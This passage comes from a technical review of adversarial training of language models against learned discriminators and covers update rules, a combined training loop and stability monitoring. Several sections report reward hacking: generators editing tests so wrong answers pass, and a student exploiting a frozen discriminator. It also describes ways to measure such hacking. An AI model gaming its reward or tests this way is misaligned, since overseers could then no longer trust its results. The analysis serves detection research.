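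RAL uses its largest penalty weight for the biomedical abstracts, where the generator gets the same instruction every time. Collapse is a particular danger there because one good abstract would answer every prompt. Bou and colleagues did not vary the weight, so the run does not show whether the penalty helped keep the abstracts diverse. Weak penalties failed to stop reward hacking on Countdown-Code.

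### Looking one step ahead

None of the five methods uses the extragradient or optimistic updates that converge in the two-number game. Extragradient Preference Optimization applies extragradient updates to language models, but its game is between policies competing for people's preferences, so it gives little evidence about a separate discriminator that learns from the generator's text.

The extra computation is an obstacle, because the trial step needs a second batch of responses. For GAD, with 256 prompts and eight responses each, that means another 2,048 responses per update.

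Optimistic updates avoid the second batch by extrapolating from the previous step. In the two-number game, the generator would use $2y_t - y_{t-1}$ in place of $y_t$, with alternating updates otherwise unchanged. This multiplies the squared distance from the solution by about 0.99 per step, so the distance falls to about 0.6 of its starting value after 100 steps, as it does with extragradient. For a language model, the equivalent reward would be

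$$r(y) = 2D_t(y) - D_{t-1}(y)$$

which needs one more scoring pass with the previous discriminator and no new responses. If the discriminator has just begun to recognise the `len(xs) == 0` habit and lowered a patch's score from 0.6 to 0.5, the generator would get 0.4 and start to abandon the habit sooner.

This reward is derived from the toy game and has clear drawbacks. Extrapolation doubles the current discriminator's noise, whereas Polyak averaging reduces it. The reward can also fall below zero, and VARL's multiplication would then favour failing answers unless the developer clips the reward. The gain may be small, since plain alternation did about as well as optimistic updates in the GAN experiments by Zhang and colleagues.

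### A combined training loop

The loop below combines these procedures. The right-hand column shows whether each line is based on an ablation or on common practice. No one has tested the whole combination.

```
PREPARE
 1  fine-tune the generator on the references           ablation (GAD)
 2  train the discriminator to score references
    above the generator's responses                     ablation (GAD)
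 3  scorer = copy of discriminator; store = empty;
    skipped = 0

REPEAT
 4  sample 8 responses to each prompt                   ablation (R-AIRL), weak
 5  reward = sigmoid(scorer(response)
                     - scorer(reference))               custom
 6  if there is a verifier, multiply by its 0 or 1      ablation (VARL)
 7  advantage = reward - mean reward of the group       ablation, but with a

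fixed reward model
 8  update the generator with a KL penalty              custom
 9  split the new responses into 3 parts; for each:     custom
10      accuracy = running average on new responses,
                   before training on them              custom
11      if accuracy > 0.75 and skipped < 50:
            leave this inner loop                       custom
12      mix in stored responses                         ablation (RARO);

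the share is custom
13      update the discriminator with the
        Bradley-Terry loss                              ablation (GAD)
14  skipped = 0 if the discriminator updated,
    otherwise skipped + 1                               custom
15  scorer = 0.995 * scorer + 0.005 * discriminator     custom
16  add the new responses to the store                  ablation (RARO)
```

Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed zero, so a developer can't safely multiply them by a verifier's result. Line 5 avoids this conflict between two of the methods by using the sigmoid of the score gap between response and reference, which always lies between 0 and 1.

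Lines 9 to 11 reconcile the gate with the extra updates by using the discriminator's measured accuracy to set how much it trains. It gets up to three updates when its accuracy is low and none when its accuracy is high. RAL's limit on skipped updates still applies. The threshold depends on the task, because a discriminator can legitimately stay above 75% accuracy when several answers are valid and the references favour some of them.

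After a thorough warm-up, the discriminator's accuracy may already be above 75%, so the gate could close at the first step and leave the generator training against a frozen reward for up to 50 steps. The gate also measures the accuracy of the discriminator being trained, but the generator's rewards come from the slower scorer, so the generator could be fooling the scorer while the discriminator's accuracy looks normal. Measuring the scorer's accuracy as well would reveal this with little extra computation.

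Lines 12 and 15 both make the reward respond more slowly, the buffer by mixing in old text and the scorer by mixing in old weights. Using both may delay it more than either ablations or theory support. The buffer has the better evidence, so a cautious first run would keep the warm-up, the Bradley-Terry loss and the buffer, and use the current discriminator directly as the scorer. Leaving out the averaged copy of the discriminator also makes the run easier to diagnose, since every change in the reward then comes from the latest discriminator update.

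## How to tell whether a joint training run is stable

Most developers monitor a run by watching the generator's average reward and the discriminator's accuracy. When a verifier supplies the reward, its values are comparable throughout the run because the same program checks the answers at step 100 and step 1,000. In joint training, both metrics depend on a model that changes during the run, so a healthy run and a failing one can produce similar plots.

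### Reading the reward curve

Suppose the generator's average reward is 0.6 at step 100 and again at step 1,000. Different versions of the discriminator gave the two scores, so they don't show whether the generator improved. A developer can check by saving the responses from step 100 and scoring them again with the step-1,000 discriminator. If they now average 0.3, the discriminator has become stricter and the generator has improved enough to keep its average at 0.6. If they average 0.8, either the current responses resemble the references less than the old ones did, or the discriminator has become worse at telling the old ones from the references.

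The level of the reward curve is somewhat informative when the reward is the discriminator's probability that a response is a reference. With balanced batches and an optimal discriminator, the average reward on generated responses can't exceed 0.5, because the Vincze-Le Cam divergence is never negative. An average of 0.6 therefore shows that the discriminator has not caught up with the generator. Unbalanced batches change this ceiling. For example, if malformed responses leave a RAL batch with two references for each generated response, the ceiling for well-formed responses is 0.67.

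Chi and colleagues use raw Bradley-Terry scores, which have no upper limit and no fixed zero, so only the gap between the teacher's and the student's scores on the same prompt is worth plotting.

Higher rewards are not a sign of a more stable run. Hong and colleagues' frozen reward model gave its highest rewards while accuracy was collapsing.

### Discriminator accuracy near 50%

An accuracy of 50% can mean that the discriminator has stopped learning, but a perfect discriminator also ends up near 50% if the generator does well. Take a task with one right answer, such as multiplication, and a generator that finds it with probability $a$. The references are always right, so

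$$D^*(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1+a}, \qquad D^*(\text{wrong}) = 0, \qquad \text{best accuracy} = 1 - \frac{a}{2}$$

At $a=0.9$, the best possible discriminator is only 55% accurate, but it scores every right answer 0.53 and every wrong answer 0, so its reward is as good as a verifier's.

Bou and colleagues observed something close to this in their multiplication runs. The discriminator was still working as its accuracy approached 50%, since it gave lower scores to answers with a larger relative error (the distance from the true product divided by the product, capped at 1). They could check this because they knew the true products.

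Without a verifier, a developer can test the discriminator on a panel of responses kept out of its training. The panel contains old generator outputs and deliberately damaged references. The average scores below are invented examples for three discriminators, each with 50% accuracy on the current batch.

| Responses | Working discriminator | Stuck discriminator | Discriminator that can't check digits |
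|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out references | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Current generator outputs | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Generator outputs from step 100 | 0.06 | 0.49 | 0.07 |
| References with one digit changed | 0.10 | 0.51 | 0.48 |

The working discriminator penalises both old mistakes and wrong digits, so its 50% is good evidence that the generator matches the references. The stuck discriminator scores everything alike. The discriminator that can't check digits still recognises the generator's early outputs, so it would have passed a test that used only old outputs. But it rewards a wrong product as much as a right one, so the generator could be making many such errors.

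A bad result on the panel is harder to interpret. Training doesn't determine the discriminator's score for a kind of text that appears in neither the references nor the current generator's outputs, unless a replay buffer supplies examples. So the discriminator may have forgotten the old outputs and still be able to learn.

If the discriminator's accuracy is 50% during joint training, a clearer test is to train a fresh discriminator on references and current outputs, then measure its accuracy on held-out examples. The best possible accuracy is (1 + TV)/2, where TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions. A fresh discriminator that reaches 70% therefore shows that TV is at least 0.4, give or take sampling error, and that the old discriminator was missing the difference. If the fresh one also stays at 50%, the result is less conclusive, because both may be too weak to find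 a difference.

### Measurements worth recording

Each of these six measurements detects a different failure, and each has a blind spot.

| Measurement | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Gold reward withheld from training | Reward hacking, when it falls as the training reward rises | Faults that the gold check doesn't cover |
| Reward model's accuracy on a fixed test set | Damage to the reward model from its own updates | Exploits that the test set doesn't contain |
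| Discriminator accuracy on replayed outputs | Forgetting, which lets the generator return to old habits | New exploits |
| Response length | Runaway growth and cycling | Faults that leave length unchanged |
| Diversity | Mode collapse | Varied but poor responses |
| Outside evaluator not used in training | Gains that exist only in the training reward | Biases that it shares with the training reward |

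**Gold reward.** Damani and colleagues report the hacking rate as an average gap between training and gold reward, which can hide some hacking. Suppose that, among 100 answers, 10 wrong ones pass because the generator edited the test, and 4 right ones fail because it accidentally broke its copy of the test. The gap is 6 points, although 10 answers passed through hacking. Counting the answers that pass the edited test but fail the original gives the correct number. Partial credit also distorts the gap. When Bou and colleagues trained on a verifier in Countdown-Code, they gave 0.2 to answers that parsed but failed, so an average reward of 0.6 meant that half the answers passed.

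A frozen reward model's accuracy on a fixed test set can't change, so Hong and colleagues' frozen model did just as well on VerifyBench after the generator had learned to exploit it. Their updated model's steady accuracy shows that the updates did no damage, but it isn't evidence that the generator had found no exploits.

A discriminator's accuracy on replayed outputs can be misleading if it has memorised them. Replay accuracy stayed high in the grant experiment by Bou and colleagues, and memorisation probably had little effect on it because the buffer was so large that the discriminator replayed the average response at most 0.5 times. With a small buffer, accuracy would need to be measured on old responses that the discriminator never trains on.

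**Response length.** Length needs two baselines, the references and the generator's own starting point. Chi and colleagues write that their method keeps the original model's length distribution. Their figures for the 14B student fit that description on two of the four prompt sets:

| Prompt set | Teacher | Student before training | Student after GAD | Change from start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat | 329 | 322 | 439 | +36% |
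| Dolly | 149 | 202 | 263 | +30% |
| SelfInst | 189 | 252 | 284 | +13% |
| Vicuna | 379 | 475 | 500 | +5% |

On Dolly, the student's replies were already longer than the teacher's before training, and training widened the gap to 77%. Monitoring only LMSYS-Chat would have shown a 33% gap.

**Diversity.** Damani and colleagues measure the diversity of their stories by the average entropy of the 15 labelled features, which falls as the stories become more alike, and by the average total variation distance from the human stories. Both measures are necessary. For example, if 90% of human stories use the past tense but only half of the generator's do, the generator has higher entropy on that feature but is at a total variation distance of 0.4 from the human stories.

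The distance also needs a baseline, because it is above zero even for two samples from the same source. For a feature with ten equally common values, two sets of 200 stories will differ by about 0.12 by chance. Comparing one half of the human stories with the other half would give the right baseline.

Neither measure detects repetition within a single response. Damani and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning produced stories that kept repeating themselves, and a comparison between stories can easily miss this kind of repetition.

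Adversarial training can also reduce diversity when it is stable. In a toy experiment, Chi and colleagues trained a student distribution with one peak to learn from a teacher distribution with several. Supervised training spread the student's probability over all outcomes, while adversarial training concentrated it on the peaks it could reach. They consider this an advantage for distillation, and it may well be one, but they don't report the diversity of their language models' replies.

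An outside evaluator can be biased even if it is independent of the training reward. Chi and colleagues, for example, asked GPT-4o to rate level of detail as well as helpfulness, relevance and accuracy. A student that drifts towards longer replies could score higher for detail even if the replies are no more useful.

### Choosing a checkpoint after the run

Bou and colleagues report each run's best held-out accuracy, and Chi and colleagues report the best-scoring checkpoint with an acceptable response length. Both results are poor evidence of stability because they leave out whatever happened after the best checkpoint.

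Reporting only a run's best checkpoint can hide instability. If Hong and colleagues had done this, their run with a frozen reward model would have scored about 58% on MATH500, nearly the same as the run with an updated one, and the results table would not have shown the paper's main finding.

Picking the best checkpoint also favours unstable runs. Chi and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 50 steps, which gives about 32 over the adversarial phase. Suppose a steady run averages 50.0 with a standard deviation of 0.3 between checkpoints, and an oscillating run averages 49.5 with a standard deviation of 1. If the checkpoints vary independently, the best of 32 is about 50.6 for the steady run and 51.6 for the oscillating one. The oscillating run scores a point higher despite its lower average, and that gap is about the size of GAD's lead over supervised training in several comparisons. Chi and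 colleagues don't describe a separate validation set, so they may have used the same prompts to choose the checkpoint and to report its score.

The effect is smaller for the multiplication task, where Bou and colleagues evaluated every 250 steps on 800 problems. At an accuracy of 94%, the standard error is about 0.8 points. If accuracy had levelled off and the last four evaluations differed only by chance, the best of them would be about 0.9 points too high. RAL's lead over the verifier was 1.1 points, and its best score came from a larger number of evaluations because it trained for longer. All the evaluations used the same problems, so the true bias is probably smaller than 0.9 points.

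Choosing hyperparameters can hide instability in the same way. Chi and colleagues searched learning rates between $10^{-6}$ and $5\times10^{-6}$ and used the lowest for GAD's adversarial phase. They don't report how GAD behaved at the higher rates, although learning-rate sensitivity is one of the main things a developer would want to know about stability.

Researchers would give a fairer picture if they chose the checkpoint on one set of prompts, scored it on another, and also reported the final checkpoint's score. Showing the full curve of the gold reward or the outside evaluator's scores over training would be better still.

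### Repeated runs, run length and scale

Four of the main papers on joint training report no repeated runs with different random seeds. Bou and colleagues' intervals match the sampling error for 800 test problems, so they don't reflect differences between training runs. Hong and colleagues averaged over eight answers to each test problem, which reduces noise only in the evaluation.

Some smaller studies did repeat their training, with three runs each in Wu and colleagues' music study, the Generative Adversarial Reasoner and Ong and colleagues' experiments. Three runs give a rough idea of the spread in scores but are weak evidence against occasional collapse. If a method collapses in a share $p$ of runs, the chance of three clean runs is $(1-p)^3$, which is still 5% when $p$ is 63%. Three clean runs therefore put the 95% upper confidence limit on the collapse rate at 63%, compared with 95%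 after one clean run and 26% after ten.

The table compares the scale of training in the four papers. Step counts are hard to compare because batch sizes differ, so the fourth column gives the number of responses the generator wrote during joint training, calculated from the published settings.

| Study | Largest generator and scoring model | Joint training steps | Responses generated |
|---|---|---|---|
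| Bou and colleagues | 32B and 235B | 2,000 to 15,000 | 2.0 to 7.7 million |
| Chi and colleagues | 14B and 14B | About 1,600 | 3.2 million |
| Hong and colleagues | 1.5B and 1.5B | About 195 | 1.6 million |
| Damani and colleagues | 8B and 8B | About 117 to 195 | 0.12 to 0.20 million |

Run length matters because some failures take time to appear. The frozen discriminator of Chi and colleagues lasted about 300 steps, or 600,000 responses, before the student exploited it. The longest run by Damani and colleagues stopped at a third of that number. Their hackable verifier failed much sooner, so their runs were long enough to expose an easy exploit, but perhaps not a subtler one.

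The longest run was on Bou and colleagues' chemistry task, where an 8B generator trained for 15,000 steps. The run made more than 50 passes over the same 17,938 problems, so it is better evidence about long training than about varied data.

The largest test was the grant experiment by Bou and colleagues. Its discriminator is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 22 billion of its weights for each token. They configured the run for 5,000 steps, but their published examples come from step 2,099, so the reported results may cover less than half the planned steps. It was a single run on one task, and its fooling rate fluctuated. No other run in the four papers had a generator with more than 14 billion weights, so it is unclear whether the fluctuations came from the scale, the long open-ended responses or chance.
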